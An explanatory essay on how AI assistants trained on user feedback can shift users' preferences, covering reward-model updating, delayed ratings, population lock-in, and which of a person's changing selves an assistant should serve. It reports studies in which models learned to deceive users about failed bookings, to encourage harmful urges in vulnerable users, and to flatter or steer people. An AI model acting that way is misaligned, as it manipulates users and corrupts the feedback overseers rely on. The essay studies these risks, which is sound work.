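Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested more directly what a language model can learn from such feedback (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

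In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from context and encourage their urges, while it behaved properly with everyone else. A test on average users would probably miss this. Adding safety training or filtering the data with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

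The experiment most like Bob's case had two turns. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users towards trying it. Like the AI in Bob's case, it gained from the user's reaction at a later step. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and they wrote the users' enjoyment into the simulation. The users also existed only for those two turns, so the experiment couldn't test whether an assistant would learn to change what a person wants over months of use.

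## The view that reward models only need to be updated

An engineer could accept that a fixed reward model misrepresents people whose preferences change and still have no objection to reward models in general. The pooled score for warm replies was wrong because the model had no information about how long each person had been using the assistant. If the developer adds the date and the user's history to the model's inputs, and refits the model as new comparisons arrive, that error should disappear. On this view, changing preferences are a problem of missing data, and companies that already buy new comparisons every week have much of what they need to solve it.

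### Fixed tastes, changing behaviour

Economists have long made a version of this argument. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating people's tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On this view, when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices, in incomes, or in what people must give up besides money.

Stigler and Becker use music as an example of behavior that looks like a changing taste but can be explained without one. Some people want to hear more good music the more of it they have heard. Stigler and Becker suppose that such a listener wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Listening builds that skill, a form of what they call consumption capital, so an hour of music gives her more appreciation than it used to. Since the same amount of appreciation now takes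 less time, she consumes more of it, although she values it exactly as before.

Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces his capacity to feel it later. If he won't settle for much less euphoria, he keeps increasing his dose even as the euphoria fades.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned this idea into a general model. In a simplified form, it has two equations:

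utility now = u(y, c, S)

change in S = c − δS

Here c is how much of the habit-forming good a person consumes now, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock that past consumption builds up and that fades at rate δ. A person is potentially addicted if consuming more today leads her to consume more later. This requires that a larger S make an extra unit of the good more valuable to her. If the habit is harmful, a larger S also lowers the utility she gets from any given amount.

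A person can therefore want something more and enjoy it less while the function u stays the same. This could describe the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can directly prove that tastes are stable. They defend the assumption as more useful than the alternative, because economists who explain behaviour by a change in taste tend to stop looking for causes.

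A reward model can do the same with a function r(history, prompt, response). In the example of the woman who didn't get a job, the same function could score the warm reply 0.85 points higher than the other reply for someone with no history and 0.41 points lower for someone with a year of conversations, because the history is part of its input.

However, nobody can collect comparisons for every possible history, and an assistant's records leave out most of what changes people, such as a divorce or a new job. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a reward model current with less data.

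### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimization to preferences that drift. They assume that every comparison has a date and that the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula can differ from one date to the next. During training, they multiply the loss for each comparison by a weight:

weight = γ^age

A comparison's age is the number of periods between it and the newest comparisons, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a comparison keeps 90% of its weight after one period and 81% after two, and its weight halves about every 6.6 periods (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). The closer γ is to 1, the closer the method is to ordinary training.

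Suppose a company has 100 periods of data, with the same number of comparisons in each. In the first 90 periods, 70% of people preferred the warm reply, and in the last ten only 40% did.

| γ | Weight halves every | Fitted share preferring the warm reply | Equally weighted periods that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 67% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 periods | 58% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 periods | 50% | 19 |
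| 0.7 | 1.9 periods | 41% | 6 |

A smaller γ brings the estimate closer to the current 40% but makes it noisier, because less of the data counts.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small language model, with simulated changes in preference. One test used survey answers on global issues and gradually blended American opinions into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 periods. The weighted method identified the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. In other tests, the preferences came from one set of scores up to a certain date and from a different set afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences, weighting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. When the preferences had not changed, it did about as well as ordinary training.

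Writing the period number into each prompt made no meaningful difference. This matters for the proposal to give a reward model more inputs, since a model may not learn to use them. In this test, the model also had to make predictions for a period missing from its training data.

The mathematical guarantee requires the developer to know a limit on how much preferences have changed in total and to have comparisons from every period. The proof also covers only a simplified class of models. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. If the total change stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual guarantees for unchanging preferences.

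γ is hard to choose in practice. For one set of tests, Son and colleagues calculated it from the date on which they had made the preferences change, but a company wouldn't know when its users' preferences changed. The same γ also applies to every subject, so old evidence that people prefer correct arithmetic loses weight as fast as old evidence about tone.

A more basic limitation is that the method weights comparisons by date, while people's preferences change with their own use. Suppose new users keep joining as others leave, so that half of each month's comparisons come from new users. The warm reply then wins 55% of the time every month, and the pooled score stays at 0.20 whatever the value of γ. Down-weighting older comparisons helps when the whole population's preferences drift, but it doesn't separate people at different stages of use.

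### Inferring a person's current preferences from a few choices

Another approach is to work out what each person wants now from her recent choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes a model that receives a short list of someone's comparisons and predicts her next one. Its developers train it on many people's comparisons, so it learns to infer preferences from choices and can do this for a new person without retraining. If her preferences change, the developer only has to replace the old examples with recent ones.

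A choice shows which option someone preferred but not how strongly. The paper therefore adds the time she took to decide, using a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until it favours one option enough. Strong preferences produce faster decisions, and the model implies that

score gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. In the model's units of time, a choice that could go either way takes 0.25 on average. A choice that goes the same way 95% of the time takes 0.15.

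In simulations with the small language model GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy from 69% to 88% for people whose preferences differed from those in the training data. For people whose preferences were similar to those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 93% to 91%.

The paper also used data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. Given 16 examples from a group left out of the training data, the model predicted that group's choices correctly 63% of the time without response times and 71% with them. Its inputs included each participant's own ratings of the foods, which made the predictions considerably easier.

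These tests show a model adapting to new people, not to the same people after they have changed. The two tasks may be similar, but a user who changes gradually will leave a mix of old and new choices. With only a few examples, it is also easy to mistake noise for change, since people in the kidney study changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time.

The paper proves that choices alone can leave its model with errors for some people even after unlimited examples, but the proof covers only a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, an ordinary statistical fit to enough varied choices by one person would recover her score gaps without any response times. Response times probably help mainly by letting a model learn more from a few examples.

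Response times would be harder to use with an assistant than with food. Someone comparing two long answers may take a minute because the choice is difficult, she reads slowly or she was interrupted. The paper acknowledges that response times may be difficult to collect. Its theory also averages the times of many people with identical preferences, but an assistant usually has one user at a time.

### Asking again after people have used the answer

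Both of these methods rely on judgements that people make when they first see an answer. Developers could also ask people again later, as the browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues does. It monitors the user's Gmail account for a message that is on the same topic as an earlier conversation and shares enough words with it. When it finds one, it shows the user the original exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

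Participants gave their second ratings an average of 44 hours after the first. Of the 71 conversations they rated twice, 54 received a different relevance score the second time, 36 lower and 18 higher. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what the assistant had said, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another tried a recipe, found parts of it confusing and was disappointed by the meal, though they hadn't rated that conversation through the extension.

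A reward model trained on the later ratings would favour answers that people still rate highly after using them. The developer would want to know about a changed rating whether the person's preferences had changed or she had only learned that the answer was bad. A rating after a month of use would also reflect the loss of novelty that Kirk and colleagues measured.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues have not retrained a model on such ratings, and their extension does not determine which rating is correct. Using the later rating assumes that people judge better afterwards. This is plausible when they have checked a fact or tried a recipe, but less clear when they have only had time to get used to something.

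The method also faces practical obstacles. Most of the 182 conversations never received a second rating, and homework accounted for 69% of them, so the method has hardly been tried on personal advice. Slow feedback may arrive after the company has replaced the model. The surveys themselves can also change people's opinions. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with her, and she became more critical of it.

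### Whose judgement goes into the model

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if a developer had a reward model that predicted exactly how any user with any history would judge any answer, its predictions wouldn't determine what the assistant should do.

They consider the proposal to make the person's cognitive state an input to a single reward function, and find two ways to read it. On the first reading, the function should return the score the person would give in her state at that moment. Adding up those scores gives real-time reward, the objective under which an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The second reading doesn't specify whose score the function should return, so adding the input leaves that question unanswered.

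The problem is most serious when an answer changes the person who receives it, because she may object to the answer beforehand and approve of it afterwards. A reward model that returns only her later judgement leaves out her earlier objection.

An invented example shows how an accurate, history-based reward model can still reward influence on the user. A plain reply is always worth 1 point to a user. A warm reply is worth 0.5 points, plus 0.2 for each warm reply she has already received.

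| Number of replies | Total if all are plain | Total if all are warm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 48 |

The user starts out preferring plain replies and would keep preferring them if she never received a warm one. Although the reward model accurately reflects her preferences at every step, an assistant that maximizes total reward over seven or more replies will send warm ones from the start, because they make her want more warmth.

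This could be a good outcome, as it is when someone learns to love music. But suppose that warm replies are always worth 1 point, while plain ones start at 1.5 and lose 0.2 for each warm reply she has received. The gap between the two is the same as before at every stage, so she makes the same choices. Yet twenty plain replies would give her 30 points, while twenty warm ones would give her only 20. In Becker and Murphy's terms, her habit is beneficial in the first version and harmful in the second.

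As with Bob's scores, comparisons reveal only the gaps, so the developer can't use them to tell which version is true. If the developer then trains an assistant to maximize total reward over many conversations, the histories it steers people towards will depend partly on numbers that the comparisons didn't determine. Training on single replies avoids this problem but ignores how those replies affect the user later.

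Stigler and Becker's economic theory doesn't settle the question either. They conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw all the consequences is better off than if someone stopped him. That depends on him having chosen the habit with this knowledge. A person who asks an assistant for advice doesn't choose how warm or flattering its replies will be, and probably has little idea how a year of them would affect her.

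Carroll and colleagues accept that models with fixed tastes are simpler, but object that they leave out the assistant's influence on users' tastes. Under standard objectives, influencing users then tends to be the best policy. A wrong description of tastes leads an economist to a bad prediction, but a developer who uses one trains an assistant to act on it.

### Up-to-date feedback can reward the wrong thing

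The examples so far are hypothetical, but some experiments and one product failure show what can happen when a model is trained on current feedback. In their 2024 experiments, Williams and colleagues retrained the model in repeated rounds, each time on ratings of its latest behaviour, so the feedback was never out of date. The model still learned to deceive users about failed bookings, and more frequent updating would have given it more opportunities to learn this. However, the users were simulated and rated each conversation immediately, so the experiments don't show what would happen if people gave their ratings after discovering that they had no booking.

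The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering was an attempt to keep the model current. OpenAI said it had meant the changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial had liked it.

OpenAI noticed the mistake and withdrew the update within days, which a defender of updating can cite as evidence. But the company acted on public complaints and its own judgement, not by adding more thumbs-up ratings to the training data. The flattery was also obvious, and users and staff would have been much slower to notice a change that people gradually got used to.

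Ratings of real conversations point to the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers used an automated method to look for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Examples included confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and writing entire personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged.

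The researchers found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on subjects such as relationships. Users rated conversations with more of this potential higher than others. A reward model fitted to those ratings would therefore score such conversations higher too, however recent the ratings were.

When people showed signs of having acted on such advice or adopted such value judgements, they tended to rate the conversations lower than usual, which suggests regret and supports asking people again later. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well. People can report regret in a follow-up only if they have discovered that something went wrong.

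This evidence is limited because most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The researchers mostly measured risk visible in the text, not harm in people's lives. They found that such conversations had become more common over time, but could not tell whether the models or the users had changed.

### Loops across a whole population

When millions of people use the same few models, each new version learns from text and ratings that the previous version helped to shape, and then influences the next round of data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and co-workers, 2025) suggests that this loop could entrench people's existing beliefs and values, make them less varied, and make some false beliefs harder to correct. A company that refits its model every month might then see its users agree with the model more and more, and conclude that the model is getting better.

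Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with language models and examined records of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of ideas in the conversations fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks. The variety of chess openings on Lichess also fell after some software updates. This makes the general idea more plausible but doesn't show that it applies to values.

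The best theoretical case for faster updating comes from Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a study at Google DeepMind. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, and represented everyone's values as points in a space of 60 dimensions. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and revises it at every step:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × user's current values

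At each step, the assistant's influence moves the user's values a fraction α of the way towards this estimate. Her values also move towards her friends' values, and a fraction w of the way towards the values that best suit current social conditions, which keep changing.

For one user without friends, under steady social change, the equations give a simple result:

user's lag behind current conditions = (α + λ) / (λ × w) steps

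With w = 0.05, a user without an assistant lags 20 steps behind. With an assistant, the lag is 40 steps if α and λ are both 0.1, their defaults in the simulations. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps, while lowering it to 0.01 increases the lag to 220. An out-of-date assistant can therefore slow its user considerably, and frequent updating removes most of the added delay.

The simulations gave similar results after a sudden change in social conditions. People took longest to recover when the assistant strongly influenced them and was slow to update its estimate of their values. In one run, people kept using their assistants heavily throughout, because each assistant still matched its user even though neither fit the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their equations, flattery makes the trap harder to escape, because users are less able to tell that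 the estimate is out of date.

The model contains no data from real users, and it assumes that at any time one set of values suits society best. Many people would dispute that, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social trend can be morally necessary.

The model leaves out any reward for moving people away from their earlier values, and this omission matters more for the argument about updating. Its assistants only pull people back towards those values, and faster updating works well under that assumption. If the assistants earned more reward from users who were easier to please, an assistant with a high λ would quickly record each change it had caused in its user and treat it as what she wanted.

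## Which of a person's changing preferences should an assistant serve?

An assistant with an up-to-date record of a user's preferences still has to decide what to do when her earlier and later preferences conflict. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

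Philosophers often speak of a person's "selves", meaning the same person at different times or in different frames of mind. An assistant could serve Alice's present self, an earlier one, or a later one looking back. It could also serve the self she would have become without AI, or an idealized self who is wiser and better informed. A more cautious assistant would make only the changes that all her selves accept.

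### What each position means for Derek

Derek's case is a good test of these positions. He longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. He isn't pursuing this ambition now, but his assistant could motivate him to.

Carroll and colleagues worked out what an AI would do if it maximized each of several objectives. The table lists their results beside the positions. It also covers Bob and the conspiracy theories, with Bob starting from his natural outlook.

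| Whose judgement counts | Objective | Derek | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present self | Myopic reward | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
| The earlier self | Initial reward | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
| The later self looking back | Final reward | Push him until the last step, then stop | Convert him |
| The self without the AI | Natural-shift reward | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
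| The self without the AI, with no influence allowed | Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| An idealized self | Privileged reward | Depends which self the designer chooses | Depends which self the designer chooses |
| Every self | ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think the AI should leave Derek alone, though they accept that this is a moral judgement readers may disagree with. Someone who admires poets more than contented people might well want the AI to push him.

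### The present self and the earlier self

An assistant can ask only a person's present self, and adults are generally entitled to run their own lives. Alice may have good reasons for wanting fast food today. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that attempts to influence users were among the behaviours people most disliked. About 18% of respondents opposed them, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

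A present wish may be a craving that the person has asked for help resisting. Myopic reward also ignores everything after the next step. Derek is still ambitious when the assistant first encourages him, so the encouragement scores well, and his later misery doesn't count.

A defender can answer that an assistant may respect someone's present wishes and still talk to him about the future. It could tell Derek that it expects him to be miserable, then help him if he still wants to be a poet. This answer is good for Derek but weaker for Alice, who had already foreseen that she would change her mind.

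In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether people have any reason to satisfy desires they no longer have. Some desires are conditional on lasting, as when a man wants to swim this evening only if he still feels like it then. Parfit imagines that in his youth he wanted to be a poet whatever he might want later, but has since lost the desire. The old ambition hardly seems to give him a reason to write poems now. He used such cases to argue against the theory that a rational person should give equal weight to every part of his life.

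Another of Parfit's cases favours the earlier self. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks for it. In middle age he asks. She may reasonably feel that she made the promise to the young man, and that the older one cannot release her from it.

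Alice's instruction is more like the Russian's promise than the poet's ambition. It has authority because she foresaw the change and asked for protection against it, not just because it came first. But if she has since recovered from her illness, an assistant that still refused would be enforcing a rule she no longer needs. She could avoid this by saying at the start what would release the assistant, such as her doctor's approval or a day's delay. Initial reward has no such conditions, so it can lead to lock-in.

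### Looking back

The final reward objective scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end, because by then they have lived through the consequences. For example, people who have finished a hard course of training are often glad they did, though they would have given up halfway if someone had let them. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is similar in one respect, because judges rate a response after it has affected them.

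Final reward is a problem because an AI can influence the person who will judge it. The AI gains by converting Bob even in a one-step interaction, because only the converted Bob gives a score.

In the stranger case of Derek, the assistant pushes him into poetry and stops just before the end, so that he goes back to his old life and ambition. He then looks back with approval on the years he hated as a poet. The rule was supposed to rely on experience, but following it here means ignoring the judgement he made during the experience.

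One could reply that the later self's approval should count only if the change that produced it was legitimate. Keswani and colleagues draw a similar distinction for moral judgements, arguing that an AI should follow a change that reflects better-formed preferences but may need to ignore one that came from neglecting relevant information. This is sensible, but the choice of which preferences to serve then depends largely on whether the change was legitimate, which the later self's approval can't establish.

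Derek can't avoid the problem by thinking harder beforehand, for a reason the philosopher L. A. Paul gives in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't fully know in advance what being a parent will be like for her, and the experience may replace the standards she would have used to judge it.

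She could ask other parents, and an assistant could tell Derek how thousands of poets felt about their lives. Paul replies that such evidence shows how people tend to fare, and that someone who decides from that evidence alone leaves out their own perspective on their life. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. Derek might want to find out, even at the risk of hating it.

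Tomašev and colleagues apply Paul's argument to assistants. They warn that an assistant that holds people to their present values may prevent the experiences that help them grow. This is a good reason not to stand in Derek's way, but a much weaker reason to push him.

### The self one would have become without the AI

People's preferences also change without AI. Natural-shift reward allows for this by scoring each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing. Under this objective, a therapy chatbot would have no reason to preserve unhealthy habits of thought that its user would soon have questioned anyway.

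It doesn't forbid influence, however. Left alone, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so by the standards of that Derek, the assistant should push him. Constrained real-time reward closes this gap by allowing only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …  | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

Here π is the AI's policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and each θ is the person's cognitive state at one step. The condition protects both Derek and Bob, but it would also prevent a French tutor from getting her pupils to enjoy French.

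A person's development without AI would not necessarily have been good. A lonely teenager who spends evenings talking to an assistant might otherwise have spent them in an extremist forum. A defender of the position can accept this and still say that a company has no right to change people who haven't asked for it, just as a surgeon may not perform even a beneficial operation without consent. But if consent is what matters, a ban on all influence goes too far, since a pupil who signs up for French lessons has asked to be changed.

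### An idealized self

Perhaps the assistant should do what the user would want if she knew all the relevant facts, thought clearly and was calm. Philosophers have long proposed standards of this kind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2004, which also imagines people as more like the people they wish they were. Such a standard would explain why an assistant should ignore a wish based on a false belief or expressed in a rage.

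Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward scores every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct. This works well if the designer chooses well. But if the designer chooses Derek's ambitious preferences, the AI pushes him into a life in which he no longer has them.

Knowing all the facts might not settle Derek's case either. He would learn that he was going to be miserable as a poet, but some people would still choose to be poets knowing that.

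Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences alone can't show what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice. Designers therefore have to bring in the judgements about what is good for people that the idealized self was meant to provide. One reply is that designers can rule out clear distortions, such as addiction, without a complete ideal. Edelman and colleagues grant this, but say that ruling out distortions only shows which preferences to ignore.

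Edelman and colleagues propose that AI systems should also represent why people value things. Derek might want to be a poet because he loves writing, because he wants to be admired, or because his father was one. If he loves writing, an assistant could help him find an hour a day for it and leave the rest of his life alone. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

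### Weighing the selves against each other

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew doesn't choose one self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a rational decision should combine the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, each with a weight:

value of an option = Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(option)

Uᵢ is how much self i values the option, and wᵢ is that self's weight. Suppose the ambitious Derek values a poet's life 10 points above his present one, while Derek the poet would value it 10 points below. If the ambitious Derek has a weight of 0.6 and the poet 0.4, the poet's life scores two points higher than his present life, and if the weights are swapped, it scores two points lower.

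Tomašev and colleagues use this idea to criticize assistants that influence their users but learn only from records of past preferences, because these assistants give all the weight to users' past selves and none to their future ones.

As the example shows, the answer can depend entirely on the weights. The formula also needs scores that mean the same thing for every self, and choices between answers can't provide them. But people already make rough trade-offs of this kind, for example when they save for retirement, and an assistant could ask Derek how much his future happiness matters to him. Rules that follow a single self also use weights, since they give that self a weight of 1 and the others 0, usually without discussion.

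### Only changes that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids comparing scores between selves. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward the AI can expect from policy π if every step is scored as the person would judge it in cognitive state θ. Θ is the set of all cognitive states she could reach under some policy. In every one of these states, she must judge the AI's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing.

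The rule does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor to become either, and Taylor would then prefer the chosen career to the other. But all of Taylor's selves think that staying undecided is worst, so persuading Taylor either way is unambiguously desirable.

Doing nothing always passes this test, because a policy only has to be as good as doing nothing to pass. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition, Pareto efficiency, which rules out a policy if another acceptable one is better for at least one self and no worse for any. Under the combined rule, called ParetoUD, the AI should help Taylor but has no reason to prefer cooking to teaching.

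Often, though, doing nothing is the only option that all of a person's selves accept. Derek the poet would rather never have become one, so he vetoes the push toward poetry. The exercise trainer has to leave Diana on the couch because her tired self objects to being nudged. Each additional self is another possible veto. If 50 selves each had an independent 95% chance of accepting a change, the chance that all of them would accept it would be below 8%.

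The number of vetoes also grows with the AI's power to influence people, because Θ includes states that only the AI could bring about. If an assistant could make Diana despise exercise, that possible Diana could veto any help with exercise, even if the assistant never intended to change her that way.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, but reply that if no action passes it, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a recommender that nobody asked for, but less so for a therapy chatbot, whose users come to it because they want to change.

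None of the objectives does well in every example, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct one. They point out that people help friends through big changes in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it, so an assistant may be able to as well.

### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that the question of which self to satisfy is too narrow. People form preferences partly by using things, so an assistant they use every day will influence their preferences whatever its objective. Designers should therefore limit how it exerts that influence. In their model, the AI tries to improve the person's estimated wellbeing over a whole course of events, but may use only policies that meet five constraints.

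**Inner coherence** means limiting conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which range from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to basic values. Kanwal and Tran's example is a man who works to support his family but takes on so many hours that the family suffers. An assistant should not make such conflicts worse. One weakness is that an assistant could also remove the conflict by getting him to care less about his family.

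**Reflective endorsement** requires that the person, looking back from the end, should not regret what happened too much:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and ε is the amount of regret that the designer tolerates. D_refl is high if she now thinks that some readily available alternative would have been better.

**Bounded influence** compares her preferences with those she would have had under a baseline policy. The baseline could be little or no intervention, or for a teaching assistant, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the gap at time t, then

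Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

Suppose a chatbot makes a woman more eager to ask it for advice than she would otherwise have been, by 3 points on a 100-point scale after one month, 6 after two and 9 after three. Each gap is within the monthly limit of δ = 10, but together they add up to 18, which exceeds a budget of B = 15 in the third month.

These formulas don't quite match their purpose. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but it limits the size of the gap, so a sudden jump of 9 points would be allowed. The budget also penalizes a change more the longer it lasts, so a child who became 3 points keener on reading and stayed that way would use it up in five months.

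**Epistemic integrity** means that the AI must not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants. It doesn't apply to moral disagreements. **Empowerment under uncertainty** means that the AI should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. For Derek, this would favour taking an evening class over resigning from his job.

Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD for so often recommending inaction, and their constraints leave more room to help. But the constraints require designers to choose the measures, the limits and the baseline, which the paper does not specify. The paper also contains no experiment. Kanwal and Tran say they aim to make such choices explicit, and they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose preferences already come from addiction or discrimination.

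### When the assistant has produced the approval

Reflective endorsement has the same problem as final reward, because the assistant may have created the self who looks back. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, has no regrets. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that appears to serve a user's wishes while shaping those wishes towards its own ends.

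Recent experiments suggest that people would fail to report some of this influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. The paper warns that users may be unaware of such influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalization changed people's decisions but did not detectably change how they rated the AI. People whose AI used personal context did report feeling more influenced, but noticing the influence didn't seem to help them resist it.

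*Who's in Charge?* used an automated classifier to search Claude's conversations for distortion. The classifier's instructions list signs such as a user saying later that the AI had talked her into a moral position, or resenting having deferred to it. She also had to connect her regret to the AI, not just regret an action. These rules are sensible for avoiding false alarms, but someone whose values the AI had changed completely would show none of the signs.

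Kanwal and Tran's other constraints provide some protection. Epistemic integrity would rule out winning Bob over with falsehoods, and bounded influence would limit how much the assistant could change his preferences. Neither would reliably stop an assistant from slowly making a woman prefer its company to her sister's, if it told no lies and stayed within its influence limit. A developer could ask her what she thought of the change at several points, including before it happened and after a month without the assistant. If she approved only while using the assistant, her approval would be weak evidence that the change was good for her. Approval that lasted through the break would be better evidence, but not proof, because some influence persists after the conversations that caused it.

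### What developers ask of their assistants

AI companies take a position on these questions when they publish guidelines on how their assistants should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its assistant's values, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it.

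This is closest to the idealized self, since it concerns what the person would say if she thought about it, whether or not she ever does. Other passages give weight to different selves. If a user has said she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should take that into account when she later asks it to do the work, which gives her earlier self some authority. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should do it her way, which respects her present self.

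Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leans more towards the user's present preferences. One of its general principles is to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, the guidelines also call for "a firm sounding board" instead of a source of praise. The February 2025 version also lets the assistant push back politely against requests that conflict with the user's best interests, so what the user wants at that moment isn't the only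 consideration.

OpenAI gives less weight to the present wishes of teenagers. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care with subjects such as romantic roleplay, and quotes advice from the American Psychological Association that young people should balance AI with human interaction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified the principles for how the assistant should relate to teenagers. Giving less weight to present wishes is easier to justify for teenagers than for adults, because teenagers' preferences are still forming and other people already make some decisions for them.

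The two companies' guidelines overlap a good deal, and under both, an assistant would probably tell Derek frankly about the life he was considering and then let him choose. Putting them into practice is harder. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. A company also can't directly observe what a user would endorse on reflection. Ratings and return visits are easier to measure, but flattery can raise both.
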